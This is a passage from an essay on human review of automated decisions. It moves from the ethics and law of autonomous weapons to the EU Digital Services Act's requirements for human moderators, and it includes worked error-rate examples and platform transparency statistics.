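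This explains why people recoil from such weapons better than it shows that the weapons are always wrong. A commander can build in some restraint beforehand, for example by setting a weapon to ignore retreating troops, but wouldn't foresee the need for a rule about a man holding up his trousers. The discretion that let Orwell spare that man also allows other soldiers to commit murder. A person under a drone usually can't tell whether it has an operator, so they may still hope for mercy when none is possible.

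Shany and Shereshevsky allow two exceptions to their argument. If autonomous weapons reduced suffering dramatically, that could outweigh the loss of choice. A weapon that imitated human restraint would also weaken their case, although its mercy would still be programmed. Heyns holds that no gain in accuracy could justify full autonomy, but Shany and Shereshevsky only set a high standard for a state to meet when it reviews whether a new weapon is lawful.

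Shany and Shereshevsky's legal case is more tentative. They find no rule in **international humanitarian law** (IHL), the law of armed conflict, that expressly requires human control over each attack. The Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old, appeals to "the laws of humanity" where no specific rule applies. But if some lawyers stretch the principle of humanity to create new duties, others may stretch military necessity to excuse more force. Shany and Shereshevsky find a stronger basis in human rights law, which protects dignity more directly. They argue that it can govern matters IHL does not address, as scholars already say of privacy in wartime.

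In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee gave this view some support, stating that countries should not deploy weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless they have established that using them conforms with the right to life. The committee left open whether any such weapon could meet this condition. Heyns and Shany were both members at the time, so its statement is not independent confirmation. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer states to agree on a specific rule.

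They do not extend their objection to decision-support systems, because they think a commander who accepts a target suggested by a program has still made a choice. Even under strong automation bias, the commander can refuse. By that reasoning, a nominal reviewer would be enough if they could formally say no. This standard seems too weak, because an operator who approves a coordinate on a list cannot see the person there, whereas Orwell could see the man holding up his trousers and had a moment to think about him.

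Neither version of the argument transfers easily to content moderation. Email providers have let machines sort spam for decades, and few people feel degraded by it. In the UN report, Heyns contrasts decisions that need only mechanical observation, such as a line call in sport, with value judgements with far-reaching consequences, such as a court's verdict. By that test, a platform can leave spam to a classifier but should perhaps involve a person before it permanently closes an account someone depends on for a living. The freedom to relent is also less attractive on a platform. A moderator who spares one abusive post on a whim is unfair to the next user who breaks the same rule, and leaves the target of the abuse exposed.

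### Who answers for a machine's mistake

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody could fairly be blamed for what the weapons do. He held that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. The programmers can't if they warned that the machine might choose unexpected targets, and the commander can't if the machine's own workings determined whom it attacked. Blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish it. Writers often call this problem the responsibility gap.

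In the United Nations report, Heyns took up the argument and added practical difficulties. The law holds commanders liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and did nothing. But a commander may not understand a weapon's software well enough to foresee what it will do. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would have to do so from another country, often with little money. Heyns also regards accountability as part of the right to life, so a wrongful killing violates that right if nobody can be held accountable for it, even if the weapon rarely errs.

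In an interview published by the Global Campus of Human Rights, one speaker imagined that people make targeting mistakes 40 per cent of the time and computers 10 per cent, and asked what should happen about the 10 per cent. At those rates, people would get 400 of every 1,000 attacks wrong and machines 100. Three hundred more wrongful attacks is a lot of harm to accept to have someone to blame, especially as Heyns admits that accountability often fails in practice even now.

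The usual reply to Sparrow is that commanders and states remain responsible. In 2019 the states in the UN weapons talks agreed that accountability must run through a responsible chain of human command. A commander who sends a poorly tested weapon into a crowded town is culpable for that decision, whatever the weapon does next, and the state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack. Compensation may not satisfy people who want someone punished. The Nuremberg tribunal, which Heyns quotes, held that individuals commit international crimes and that the law can be enforced only by punishing them.

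That leaves the case in which everyone behaved reasonably, but a well-tested weapon, used in a suitable place, hits an ambulance for a reason nobody could have foreseen. When a guided missile hits an ambulance because a fin broke, people call it an accident and do not insist on finding someone to blame. Sparrow's supporters could say the first case is different because the weapon selected the ambulance, but the more predictable a weapon is, the more its failures resemble the broken fin. The responsibility gap therefore looks narrower than Sparrow suggests, and is mainly a problem for weapons whose choices their users cannot predict.

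Adding a reviewer may only appear to close the gap in responsibility. Shany and Shereshevsky imagine a commander in heavy fighting whose software reports a weapons cache in a residential building and puts the chance of civilians there at zero. If the software is wrong and the commander has no other source of information, they could not have known of the error. Punishing them would make them another of Elish's moral crumple zones.

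Shany and Shereshevsky note that the law holds soldiers criminally responsible even when they acted under great pressure, since they still had a choice. But pressure is different from ignorance, because a soldier who gives in to pressure to shoot a prisoner knows what is happening, while the commander with the false report does not. It seems fair to blame a reviewer only if a careful person in the same position would have had a reason to refuse.

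The responsibility gap is much smaller in content moderation, because the company that runs the classifier is easy to identify and can put the post back. Few users would care which contractor confirmed the removal. Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, explains that a platform can be fined or sued if it fails to give users the explanations the Act requires.

### Being heard by a person

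Users may lack a way to make the company listen. Suppose a classifier removes a post in which a woman quotes a threat that someone sent her. The words match the rule against threats, but she was reporting abuse. She would want the platform to tell her which rule it applied, and then have someone who can restore the post consider her explanation. Nicolas Suzor, a legal scholar whose work Husovec discusses, argues that an outcome is not legitimate without a fair process, and that platforms make and enforce their rules out of public view.

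It is less obvious that she needs a human. A language model can read the surrounding conversation and write a reason, and may do this better than a moderator who has ten seconds. But that reason may not be what produced the decision. A person can also notice that the rule itself is wrong for the case and raise this with the people who wrote it, whereas an automated appeal will usually apply the rule again. Husovec adds that if companies can enforce their rules with imperfect technology, individuals need their own means of correcting it, without waiting for a regulator to act.

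Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, thinks lawmakers pay too much attention to individual cases. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes a shift from treating each post as a claim of right that trumps other interests to balancing interests across a whole system. Any system this large will make mistakes, so a platform must decide which mistakes to risk and how often. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that lawmakers have wrongly modelled moderation on courts, and that giving users ever more rights of review produces "accountability theatre". A review in the online journal Jotwell compares the model Douek rejects to a Roman emperor deciding each gladiator's fate with his thumb.

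The numbers support Douek on hearings before removal. Husovec cites a three-month period in which Facebook took down 914.5 million pieces of content, or about ten million a day. Giving every author a five-minute hearing first would take about 139,000 moderators, each working six hours a day. If only 1 per cent of authors appealed, hearing those appeals would take about 1,400 moderators.

Douek's objection would stand even if a platform could afford all the hearings. Suppose a new classifier wrongly removes 10,000 posts in a regional dialect, and 200 of the affected users appeal. Even if moderators hear all 200 appeals fairly and restore those posts, the other 9,800 stay offline. Comparing the classifier's error rates across dialects before launch could have protected all 10,000. Douek wants the law to concentrate on such early decisions because they affect far more posts than any appeal does.

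Husovec agrees that appeals alone cannot correct errors that fall unequally on different groups, since appeals depend on people's ability to defend themselves. But he argues that users have rarely appealed because they had no credible remedy short of going to court, and that they may behave differently once they have one. Appeals can also help a platform adjust its classifier if somebody notices, for example, that 200 complaints involve the same dialect.

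Both sides have a point, and a platform can act on both. The platform's low average error rate doesn't help the woman who quoted a threat, and it doesn't excuse leaving a known mistake in place. But her successful appeal doesn't show that the system is fair to other people. When money is short, an hour spent fixing a classifier that misclassifies posts in a dialect will probably help more people than an hour spent on appeals.

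The weapons debate has a similar disagreement between Arkin, who looks at total deaths, and Heyns, who looks at what each person is owed. But a target has almost no chance of a hearing. The closest equivalent is surrender, which obliges the attacker to hold fire, and Heyns warned in the UN report that it would be difficult for robots to recognise.

### What each argument demands in practice

Taken literally, the dignity argument requires a person to approve every attack on human beings after considering the people who would be attacked. Few existing weapons would meet that requirement, and Heyns is less strict. He accepts weapons under meaningful human control, and one form of control he recognizes is a commander's decision to use a weapon only where there are no civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky require that a person be able to intervene during the attack, which a human on the loop can do.

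Under the responsibility argument, someone in command must be responsible for the weapon's use but need not approve each shot. In the UN report, Heyns suggested that states could assign responsibility before they use a weapon, fit it with recording devices and review the footage of every lethal use. An officer who has chosen the weapon's target types, area and operating hours can fairly be held responsible for those choices. On a platform, the equivalent is the manager who sets the confidence threshold at which a classifier removes a post.

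The right to be heard calls for a human to hear appeals, with the ability to see the context, restore the post and give reasons. The classifier can act first, as long as the post will still be worth restoring if the appeal succeeds. A candidate whose post is restored the day after an election gains little, so in such cases a person would have to hear the appeal within hours or review the post before the platform removes it.

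## What content moderation law requires of human reviewers

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a platform remove a post without human involvement, which it requires only after someone complains. The Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to the rest since February 2024 (Enarsson, 2025, *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*). Other laws set deadlines that may be too short for a person to review a post.

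### A removal under the Digital Services Act

In the earlier example, a woman posted a threat that someone had sent her. Another user might see only the threatening words and report the post as illegal.

Under Article 16, anyone can send such a notice. It should explain why the post is illegal, give the post's exact location and normally name the person reporting it. The platform must decide in a timely, diligent and objective way. If it uses software to decide, it must tell the person who sent the notice. If a careful company could see from the notice that the post is illegal, without a detailed legal examination, the law treats the platform as knowing about it, and the platform may become liable if it doesn't take the post down quickly.

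The Act allows a platform to remove a post on a classifier's decision alone. A recital in the final text (Council of the EU, 2022) expressly covers removals made "exclusively by automated means". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Article 14 requires the platform to apply its rules with regard for users' rights and to describe in its terms how it uses algorithms and human review, but it does not require a person to look at the post.

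Once the platform removes the post, Article 17 entitles the woman to a statement of reasons. The platform must tell her which law or rule she broke, which facts it relied on and how she can contest the decision. It must also disclose whether software found the post or helped to decide on it. The same duty applies if the platform makes a post harder to find, stops its author earning money from it or suspends an account. It does not apply to bulk deceptive advertising.

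She then has at least six months to complain to the platform under Article 20, free of charge and without having to cite any law. If her complaint gives good enough grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Husovec infers that a platform must keep a copy of a removed post until the time for complaints runs out, since otherwise it would have nothing to restore. If the platform had left the post up, the person who reported it could have complained instead. The duty to involve qualified staff applies at this stage, although small companies are exempt unless their platforms are very large.

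Finally, Article 21 lets the woman take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. She need not complain to the platform first, and she can also go to court. The Act's recitals call for rules on conflicts of interest for the "natural persons" who resolve these disputes, so its drafters evidently expected people to decide them. One such body is the Appeals Centre Europe in Ireland. In Tech Policy Press' *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, Thomas Hughes of the Appeals Centre explained that it checks decisions against the platform's own policies, with human rights standards in mind, and that its rulings do not bind the platform. Husovec describes the system as one of second opinions, which platforms must pay for if they lose. Few people ask for one. In *DSA appeals do they work*, Maynard counted about one outside dispute for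 every 3,000 internal complaints that the largest platforms decided in half a year.

If a user never complains, a person may therefore never review the post. Enarsson concludes that the Act shifts part of the responsibility for human review to users, who have to ask for it. Article 12 gives every user a way to contact the company that doesn't rely solely on automated tools, but it doesn't require the employee who replies to have any power over the post.

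The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are and how often they may be wrong. The second is roughly the machine's error rate, *e*, in the break-even formula. Platforms must also report how many complaints led them to reverse a decision, but not how many of those reversals were correct. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether its reviewers are correcting errors or adding new ones.

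### Two readings of Article 20(6)

Paragraph 5 of Article 20 requires a platform to send each complainant a reasoned decision. Under paragraph 6, the platform must take those decisions "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and it may not base them "solely" on automated means. Lawyers disagree about whether this means a qualified person must help decide every complaint, or whether software may decide individual complaints as long as qualified staff supervise the system as a whole.

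The choice matters more now that language models can read a complaint and write a tailored reply. If the law only requires people to supervise the system, a platform could let a model answer nearly every complaint.

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue for this second reading in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They point to the word "supervision", which seems to allow staff to oversee the work without examining each case. They also rely on Recital 58, under which complaint-handling systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, "subject to human review" describes the systems, not the individual complaints.

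The second half of paragraph 6 is harder to fit with this reading. The decisions that must not be solely automated are those described in paragraph 5, which are the replies to individual complainants. If a model reads the woman's complaint, rejects it and writes the reply without any employee seeing it, it is hard to call that decision anything but solely automated, even if an expert checked a sample of other decisions last month. Also, if supervising the system were enough, the rule against solely automated decisions would add nothing to the supervision requirement.

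Paragraph 6's reference to solely automated decisions would be pointless if supervisors could satisfy it just by training and correcting the software. A defender of the second reading could argue that this work shapes every decision, and Griffin and Stallman do say that all moderation systems are hybrids of human and machine, since people design the software and supply the examples it learns from. By that standard, however, no complaint decision would ever be solely automated. Recital 58 can't settle the matter, because a recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it.

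The argument from cost is weaker than it first appears. Griffin and Stallman report that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and they quote Douek's view that even the appeals would overload any practical workforce. They also put the number of Facebook's moderators at 15,000. By the earlier estimate, if 1 per cent of users whose content Facebook removed appealed, the company would need about 1,400 moderators to hear the appeals, less than a tenth of its moderation workforce. If 10 per cent appealed, it would need about 14,000, or nearly the whole workforce. Both estimates use worldwide removals, while the Act protects only users in the EU. Whether a large platform can afford human review of every complaint therefore depends mainly on how many people complain, and a free and easy complaint system will encourage more people to do so.

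Griffin and Stallman's argument about quality is better. Moderators already work to strict quotas, and giving them more complaints may only lead them to approve more of the machine's decisions without thinking. The Act has almost no rules on moderators' pay or working conditions. Griffin and Stallman also doubt that it serves anyone's dignity to have a badly paid worker on the other side of the world glance at their post. They would rather have a smaller, better-trained staff study representative samples of decisions and correct the system's faults. But they think people who lose their accounts altogether should generally be able to appeal to a person.

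This may well be the better way to reduce errors, for the reasons Douek gives, but it doesn't help the woman if her complaint isn't in the sample. Under the second reading, she could not insist that anyone read her explanation that she was reporting abuse. Husovec's account falls between the two. He writes that humans must oversee complaint decisions, and that platforms must at least respond properly to the objections raised. A stock rejection would not meet that minimum, whether a person or a model sent it, but a careful reply from a model might.

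On balance, the wording favours requiring a human to take some part in each decision, at least when the platform rejects a complaint. That part could be fairly small. Software could sort the complaints and draft the replies, and a moderator with the power to change the outcome could approve them. A platform could therefore meet this standard with nominal review, which would cost money and help nobody. The word "qualified" offers some protection against this, since a moderator who cannot read the language of a post is hardly qualified to judge it.

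### What courts and regulators have decided so far

As of October 2026, no court or regulator appears to have chosen between the two readings. Enarsson wrote in 2025 that there was little case law on the Act and no clear guidance from the EU's Court of Justice. Platforms must therefore choose an interpretation at their own risk.

In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence when they appealed. Meta, which owns both platforms, can still contest this. If the Commission is right, the defect would undermine human review under either reading, because a moderator who sees only the post has little more to go on than the classifier had and would miss the woman's explanation.

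According to Courthouse News, Hughes has linked many moderation failures to weak review of context and limited language expertise. The Appeals Centre sees only disputes that people bring to it, so its cases can't show how common these failures are. The Act helps outsiders look into the problem by requiring the largest platforms to publish how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language, including for complaints, and their qualifications. If a platform reports no moderators who read Maltese, it will struggle to show that qualified staff supervise its decisions on complaints about Maltese posts.

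### Two other European rules on human review

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes platforms liable for unlicensed copies of protected works unless they make serious efforts to keep them offline, which in practice encourages them to scan uploads with filters. A filter can match a film clip but may not recognise that it is part of a parody, which the law allows. Article 17(9) therefore gives users a right to complain and makes decisions to block or remove their uploads "subject to human review". The Court of Justice has treated this complaint mechanism as one of the safeguards for free expression when a filter blocks lawful content by mistake.

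The Copyright Directive requires human review of decisions, whereas Recital 58 of the DSA refers to human review of systems. This difference supports Griffin and Stallman, because it shows that EU lawmakers had already required human review of decisions and chose looser wording three years later. But the DSA also forbids solely automated decisions on complaints, which the directive does not do explicitly. The lawmakers may have meant the same thing both times.

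Until a court settles the dispute over Article 20(6), a user's right to human review may depend on the platform's reason for removing a post. If a platform blocks a parody video as copyright infringement, its maker can demand that a person review the decision, but if the platform removes the video as harassment, the maker has only the disputed right under Article 20(6).

The 2021 regulation on terrorist content requires human oversight earlier, while automated tools are running, whether or not anyone complains. Once a national authority finds that terrorists are exploiting a platform, the company must take measures to protect it. The company doesn't have to use automated tools, but if it does, Article 5 requires safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to keep the tools accurate and avoid removing lawful material.

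There is good reason not to wait for complaints in this field, because people who fear attracting police attention may be reluctant to contest a removal for terrorism, even if their posts were lawful. A filter may confuse a news report about an attack with a recruitment video, since the two can contain the same footage. The United Nations human rights chief has warned that moderation of this kind can fall disproportionately on particular religious and ethnic groups.

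The regulation doesn't specify how many of the tool's results a person must verify. A platform might verify them by checking every proposed removal, which would put a human in the loop, or by letting the tool act and checking a sample afterwards. Only the first method lets a reviewer protect a lawful news report before it is removed.

### Deadlines that leave little time for a person

Under Article 3 of the same regulation, a platform that receives a removal order for terrorist content from a national authority has one hour to remove the content or block access to it throughout the EU. The hour starts when the order arrives, at any time of day.

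A government official has already judged the content by then, so a human is still involved, though not one who works for the platform. If the order comes from another EU country, the authority in the platform's home country can check whether the order seriously breaches the regulation or fundamental rights. The authority has 72 hours for this check, but the platform must obey the order within one hour.

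In India, a February 2026 amendment to the internet rules cut the time platforms have to obey a court or government order to remove content from 36 hours to three. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without consent, including one made with AI, after a valid request from the person shown. No official examines the request first, so the platform has to judge whether it is genuine, and it can rarely tell from an image whether the person shown agreed to publication. The Act also protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, so removing it without much investigation is often safest for the company.

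The DSA sets no limit in hours for ordinary notices, though under its recitals platforms are expected to act without delay on threats to life or safety. Companies that signed a voluntary EU code on hate speech, which Enarsson discusses, agreed to review most reports within 24 hours.

To see what these limits mean for staffing, suppose 600 posts reach a platform at the same moment and a moderator needs ten minutes to understand the context of each, for a total of 100 hours of work. For the table, suppose also that everyone is on duty when the posts arrive under the two shortest limits, and that each moderator works six hours a day under the other two.

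| Rule | Time limit | Has an official already judged the post? | Moderators needed for 600 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | 1 hour | Yes | 100 |
| India's rules on official orders | 3 hours | Yes | 34 |
| EU hate speech code (voluntary) | 24 hours for most reports | No | 17 |
| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours | No | 9 |

Even if removal orders are rare, a one-hour limit means somebody must always be available. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees working 35-hour weeks. A platform that wanted a reader of each of the EU's 24 official languages always on duty would need about 120 employees, even if it received no orders. Only a large company can afford this, but the terrorist content regulation has no exemption for small ones.

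Ten minutes may also be far too little for a hard case. In May 2023 a Pakistani politician called in parliament for public officials, himself included, to be hanged, and a news outlet posted the speech on Facebook. Meta's software flagged the video 45 times as a possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers, who may each have been quick, disagreed about it, so the company needed a further team with expertise in the subject to settle the matter. That team decided that the video broke no rule, and Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on selected cases, later agreed.

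Some judges have wanted longer still. Vargas (2025) recalls in *The digital prior restraints* that in 1971 three judges of the US Supreme Court objected to having less than a week to decide whether two newspapers could publish a secret report on the Vietnam War. The European Media Freedom Act, an EU law that protects news organisations, also allows more time than the shortest deadlines. Before a very large platform suspends a news outlet's account or restricts its content for breaking the platform's own terms, it must normally give its reasons and allow the outlet 24 hours to reply.

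These cases are unusually difficult. A platform doesn't need to debate another copy of an execution video it has already identified, and a machine can block the copy within seconds. In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, the Court of Justice held that EU law lets courts order a platform to remove posts identical or equivalent to one already found illegal. Enarsson thinks this suggests the use of automated tools. Automation is sensible for exact copies of a video that is illegal in any setting, but it is riskier for words. The woman's post repeats word for word the threat she received, so a machine that looks only for matching words would treat her as the person who made the threat.

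A short deadline therefore does less damage when the platform only has to recognise material that someone has already judged carefully than when it has to make the first judgement itself. In the break-even formula, *w*, the cost of delay, jumps when the deadline passes, because the platform then risks a penalty as well as further harm to the victim. Wrongly removing one lawful post usually costs the company much less, so a platform in doubt will tend to remove the post and leave any human review for a later complaint.

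That later review may not be available if the platform was following an official order. According to Husovec, users generally cannot use the DSA's internal complaint system against an order that meets the Act's requirements, and must challenge the order itself. He argues that they should still be able to complain if the platform went further than the order required, for example by removing a whole discussion when the order named only one post.

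## Where to place reviewers in a moderation system

The Digital Services Act requires qualified staff only for handling complaints, so platforms are mostly free to decide where else to use their moderators. A moderator can check a post before the platform removes it, check the removal afterwards, or review it only if the user appeals. Moderators who would add errors by checking every decision can correct thousands of errors by checking only the doubtful ones.

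### A procedure for sorting posts

A platform can place its reviewers in five steps:

1. Sort content by how much harm a mistake would do and how much context a decision needs.
2. Let the machine act alone on content where tests show that it is reliable.
3. Send people the cases about which the machine is least certain, starting with those that could do the most harm.
4. Have experts check a random sample of the remaining decisions, including decisions to leave posts up.
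5. Let users complain about any decision to someone who can reverse it.

How severe a post is and how much context it takes to judge it are separate questions. An image of child abuse is among the worst things anyone can post, but recognising a copy of a known image takes no judgement. Leaving up or removing a joke about a local mayor may do little harm, but only someone who follows the town's politics may understand the joke.

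| | Little context needed | Much context needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Grave harm** | Copies of known abuse images: the machine removes them at once | Possible threats, footage of attacks: a person decides quickly |
| **Lesser harm** | Spam: the machine removes it, and staff check samples | Satire, insults: a person decides doubtful cases and complaints |

A platform can find out where a tool is reliable by running it without letting it act. Meta does this before fully launching a new tool, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The company logs what the tool would have done, and reviewers check those decisions against current posts, because a tool that did well on old examples may do worse on new ones.

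Human review of exact copies is mostly wasted, and for abuse images it is harmful. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent more than two million reports of shared abuse images and videos to the US clearing house for such material, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Reviewing each for one minute would have occupied about 85 moderators full-time for the whole quarter. It is better to have a person check each image carefully once, when it is added to the list of known material. One wrong entry on that list can cause thousands of wrongful removals, so Griffin and Stallman recommend in their Verfassungsblog article looking for flaws in how such lists are compiled instead of correcting the removals one by one.

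Copies need more care when the material is lawful in some settings. Google (2022) gives the example of a Hitler speech at the Nuremberg rallies, which may break YouTube's hate speech rule on its own but would probably be allowed in a documentary that condemns the Nazis. News reports and satire raise the same problem. A comedian, for example, may repeat a slur to mock the people who use it. In local politics, a phrase that outsiders hear as a threat may be a common figure of speech.

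### Reviewing the least certain removals

Suppose the invented platform's classifier has removed 1,000,000 posts, 40,000 of them wrongly. The moderators again catch 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly reverse 3 per cent of the correct decisions. As before, reviewing every removal would correct 28,000 errors and create 28,800 new ones, this time by putting harmful posts back online.

The classifier also gives each removal a confidence score. Of the 100,000 removals with the lowest scores, 25,000 are wrong. If moderators review only these 100,000, they correct 17,500 of the wrong removals and wrongly reverse 2,250 of the 75,000 correct ones. This reduces the total number of mistakes from 40,000 to 24,750, with a tenth of the work.

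The other 900,000 removals contain 15,000 mistakes, an error rate of 1.7 per cent. This is well below these moderators' break-even rate of about 4.1 per cent, so reviewing these removals would fix 10,500 mistakes but wrongly reverse 26,550 correct decisions.

All of this depends on the confidence scores. If they were unrelated to mistakes, the 100,000 posts would contain only 4,000 mistakes, and reviewers would correct 2,800 of them but turn 2,880 correct decisions into mistakes. The platform therefore has to check that low scores go with mistakes, separately for each language and type of content, because a classifier that misreads a dialect may do so with high confidence every time.

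Sampling can reveal such confident mistakes, but only if the people who check the sample are very accurate. Suppose the platform samples 2,000 of the 900,000 removals that nobody reviewed. About 33 will be wrong. The ordinary moderators would find 23 of those and also object to 59 correct removals, so they would report 82 mistakes, more than twice the actual number. This is another reason to use the small expert staff that Griffin and Stallman propose. The platform also needs to sample posts that it left up, because checking removals cannot reveal threats that the classifier missed.

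### Before removal, after removal or on appeal

Only review before removal can prevent wrongful removals altogether. It suits news and election material, which may no longer matter by the time someone restores it. YouTube normally sends many flagged videos to reviewers first, and each quarter they clear millions that its software had flagged, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). However, a real threat stays online while it waits for review. A platform can reduce the harm by showing the post to fewer people until a reviewer reaches it.

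Reviewing content after removal ends the harm at once and reduces pressure on the moderator, but the author's content stays offline until the review. The moderator also reviews a decision the machine has already made, which may encourage automation bias.

Appeals give moderators information that the classifier lacked, since users can explain what they meant. They also add little review work, because most users whose posts were rightly removed don't appeal. But most users whose posts were wrongly removed don't appeal either. Suppose 20 per cent of users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 2 per cent of those whose posts were rightly removed. The platform then receives 8,000 appeals from the first group and 19,200 from the second, or 27,200 in total. Moderators restore 5,600 of the wrongly removed posts and mistakenly restore 576 of the rightly removed ones, but they never see the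 32,000 wrong removals that nobody appealed.

| Who gets reviewed | Reviews | Wrong removals corrected | Harmful posts restored | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Everybody | 1,000,000 | 28,000 | 28,800 | 40,800 |
| The 100,000 least certain cases | 100,000 | 17,500 | 2,250 | 24,750 |
| Users who appeal | 27,200 | 5,600 | 576 | 34,976 |
| The least certain cases, then appeals | 123,655 | 20,650 | 2,825 | 22,175 |

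Appeals correct slightly more mistakes per 100 reviews than the check on uncertain cases (21, against 17.5), but they reach far fewer mistakes overall. Using both works best. The last row assumes that people appeal at the same rates after a moderator has confirmed a removal, and that reviewers are as accurate on the second review, which may be optimistic.

The number of reviews also determines how much harmful material moderators have to see. Griffin and Stallman describe the work as inherently repetitive, unpleasant and psychologically taxing. Meta requires its contractors to provide psychological support, including a 24-hour service. This support is necessary, but it helps moderators only after they have seen the material. Checking 100,000 posts instead of a million spares moderators 900,000 viewings, although the doubtful posts that remain may be just as distressing.

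### How the example compares with real platforms

Between January and June 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, comments and similar items in the EU, not counting advertisements and Marketplace listings. Software made 81 per cent of those removals. The table shows selected categories, with percentages calculated from the totals in Meta's transparency report.

| Facebook rule | Automated share of removals | Complaints per 100 removals | Restored per 100 complaints |
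|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4 | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55 |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 71% | 17 | 41 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18 | 16 |
| All removals | 81% | 9 | 35 |

Meta divides the work much as recommended here. Software handles nearly all the spam, and people decide most cases of bullying and possible threats. Users also complain less often about spam removals than about any other kind of removal in the table.

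Complaints about nudity removals succeeded three times as often as complaints about threats. Human decisions may be more accurate, but moderators may also be reluctant to overrule a colleague. Hateful conduct doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because software made about half of those removals but users won only 12 per cent of their complaints. The ratios are approximate, since some complaints concerned posts that Facebook had removed before January.

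Facebook restored 786,034 items after 2.25 million complaints, equivalent to 3.3 per cent of the removals. If the restorations were justified, the true error rate was probably higher, because most users never complained.

Meta also publishes the share of automated removals that it later reversed, which was 4.1 per cent for everything its software acted on across Facebook and Instagram. For ordinary Facebook content, the share ranged from 5.9 per cent in Slovenian to 24.7 per cent in Maltese, with English at 10.7 per cent and Italian at 23.1 per cent. Meta warns that some restored posts were not errors and that some errors are never restored. A high rate might also mean that users in one country complain more. Still, differences this large give Meta good reason to have experts check samples in Italian and Maltese.

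TikTok automates more of its moderation. In the first half of 2026 it removed around 104 million items in the EU, 94.1 per cent of them without human review, according to the trade publication Social Media Today (2026). The total is hard to compare with earlier ones because TikTok had begun to count comments, as Global Dating Insights explains. For the second half of 2025, TikTok reported that 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". If that rate held in 2026, its software still made about 2.3 million wrong removals in six months. But an error rate of 2.4 per cent is below the hypothetical moderators' break-even point, so having them check every removal would make matters worse.

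Appeals against moderation decisions often succeed in the EU. According to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), people contested 165 million decisions and platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them. Independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they resolved. Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people mostly contest decisions they think are wrong.

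### YouTube's reliance on automation in 2020

In spring 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home, YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review. YouTube knew this would take down some harmless videos, but removing only what the remaining staff could check would have left more harmful ones online.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
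| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) gives the number of second-quarter removals, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the first-quarter total and the numbers of appeals and reinstatements. The success rate of appeals probably doubled because a larger share of the removals were wrong. A surge in appeals can't explain the change, because users appealed against a little under 3 per cent of removals in both quarters. Reinstated videos rose from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of all removals, but nobody knows how many wrong removals users didn't appeal against.

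This natural experiment is not a clean test of what reviewers contribute, because YouTube reduced human review and set its software to remove more videos at the same time. Either change could have caused the extra mistakes. YouTube also deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Many of those removals were no doubt correct. Without an estimate of the harm those videos would have done, the appeal figures cannot show whether YouTube made the wrong choice.

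To limit the damage, YouTube sensibly put extra staff on appeals and mostly stopped issuing strikes, which can lead to a user losing their channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. A platform that lacks reviewers can at least reduce the harm from the machine's mistakes. Later that year YouTube brought back more reviewers, and one of its executives said they were especially needed for hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*.

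Instagram removed more than 380,000 posts for alleged terrorist content in the same quarter and recorded no appeals, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Users had appealed about 8,100 such removals in the previous quarter. Meta had warned users that it might not consider their appeals. With no appeals recorded, counting successful ones would have suggested that Instagram made no mistakes, however many it had made.

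### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers may also disagree about the right decision, as two moderators did over the Pakistani politician's speech about hanging public officials. Software reported the video 45 times, but only the reports reviewed by these two reached ordinary moderators, according to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024).

The video stayed up because the news outlet was in "cross-check", a Meta programme that gives some accounts an extra review before a removal takes effect. Without that protection, the outcome could have depended on which moderator saw the post.

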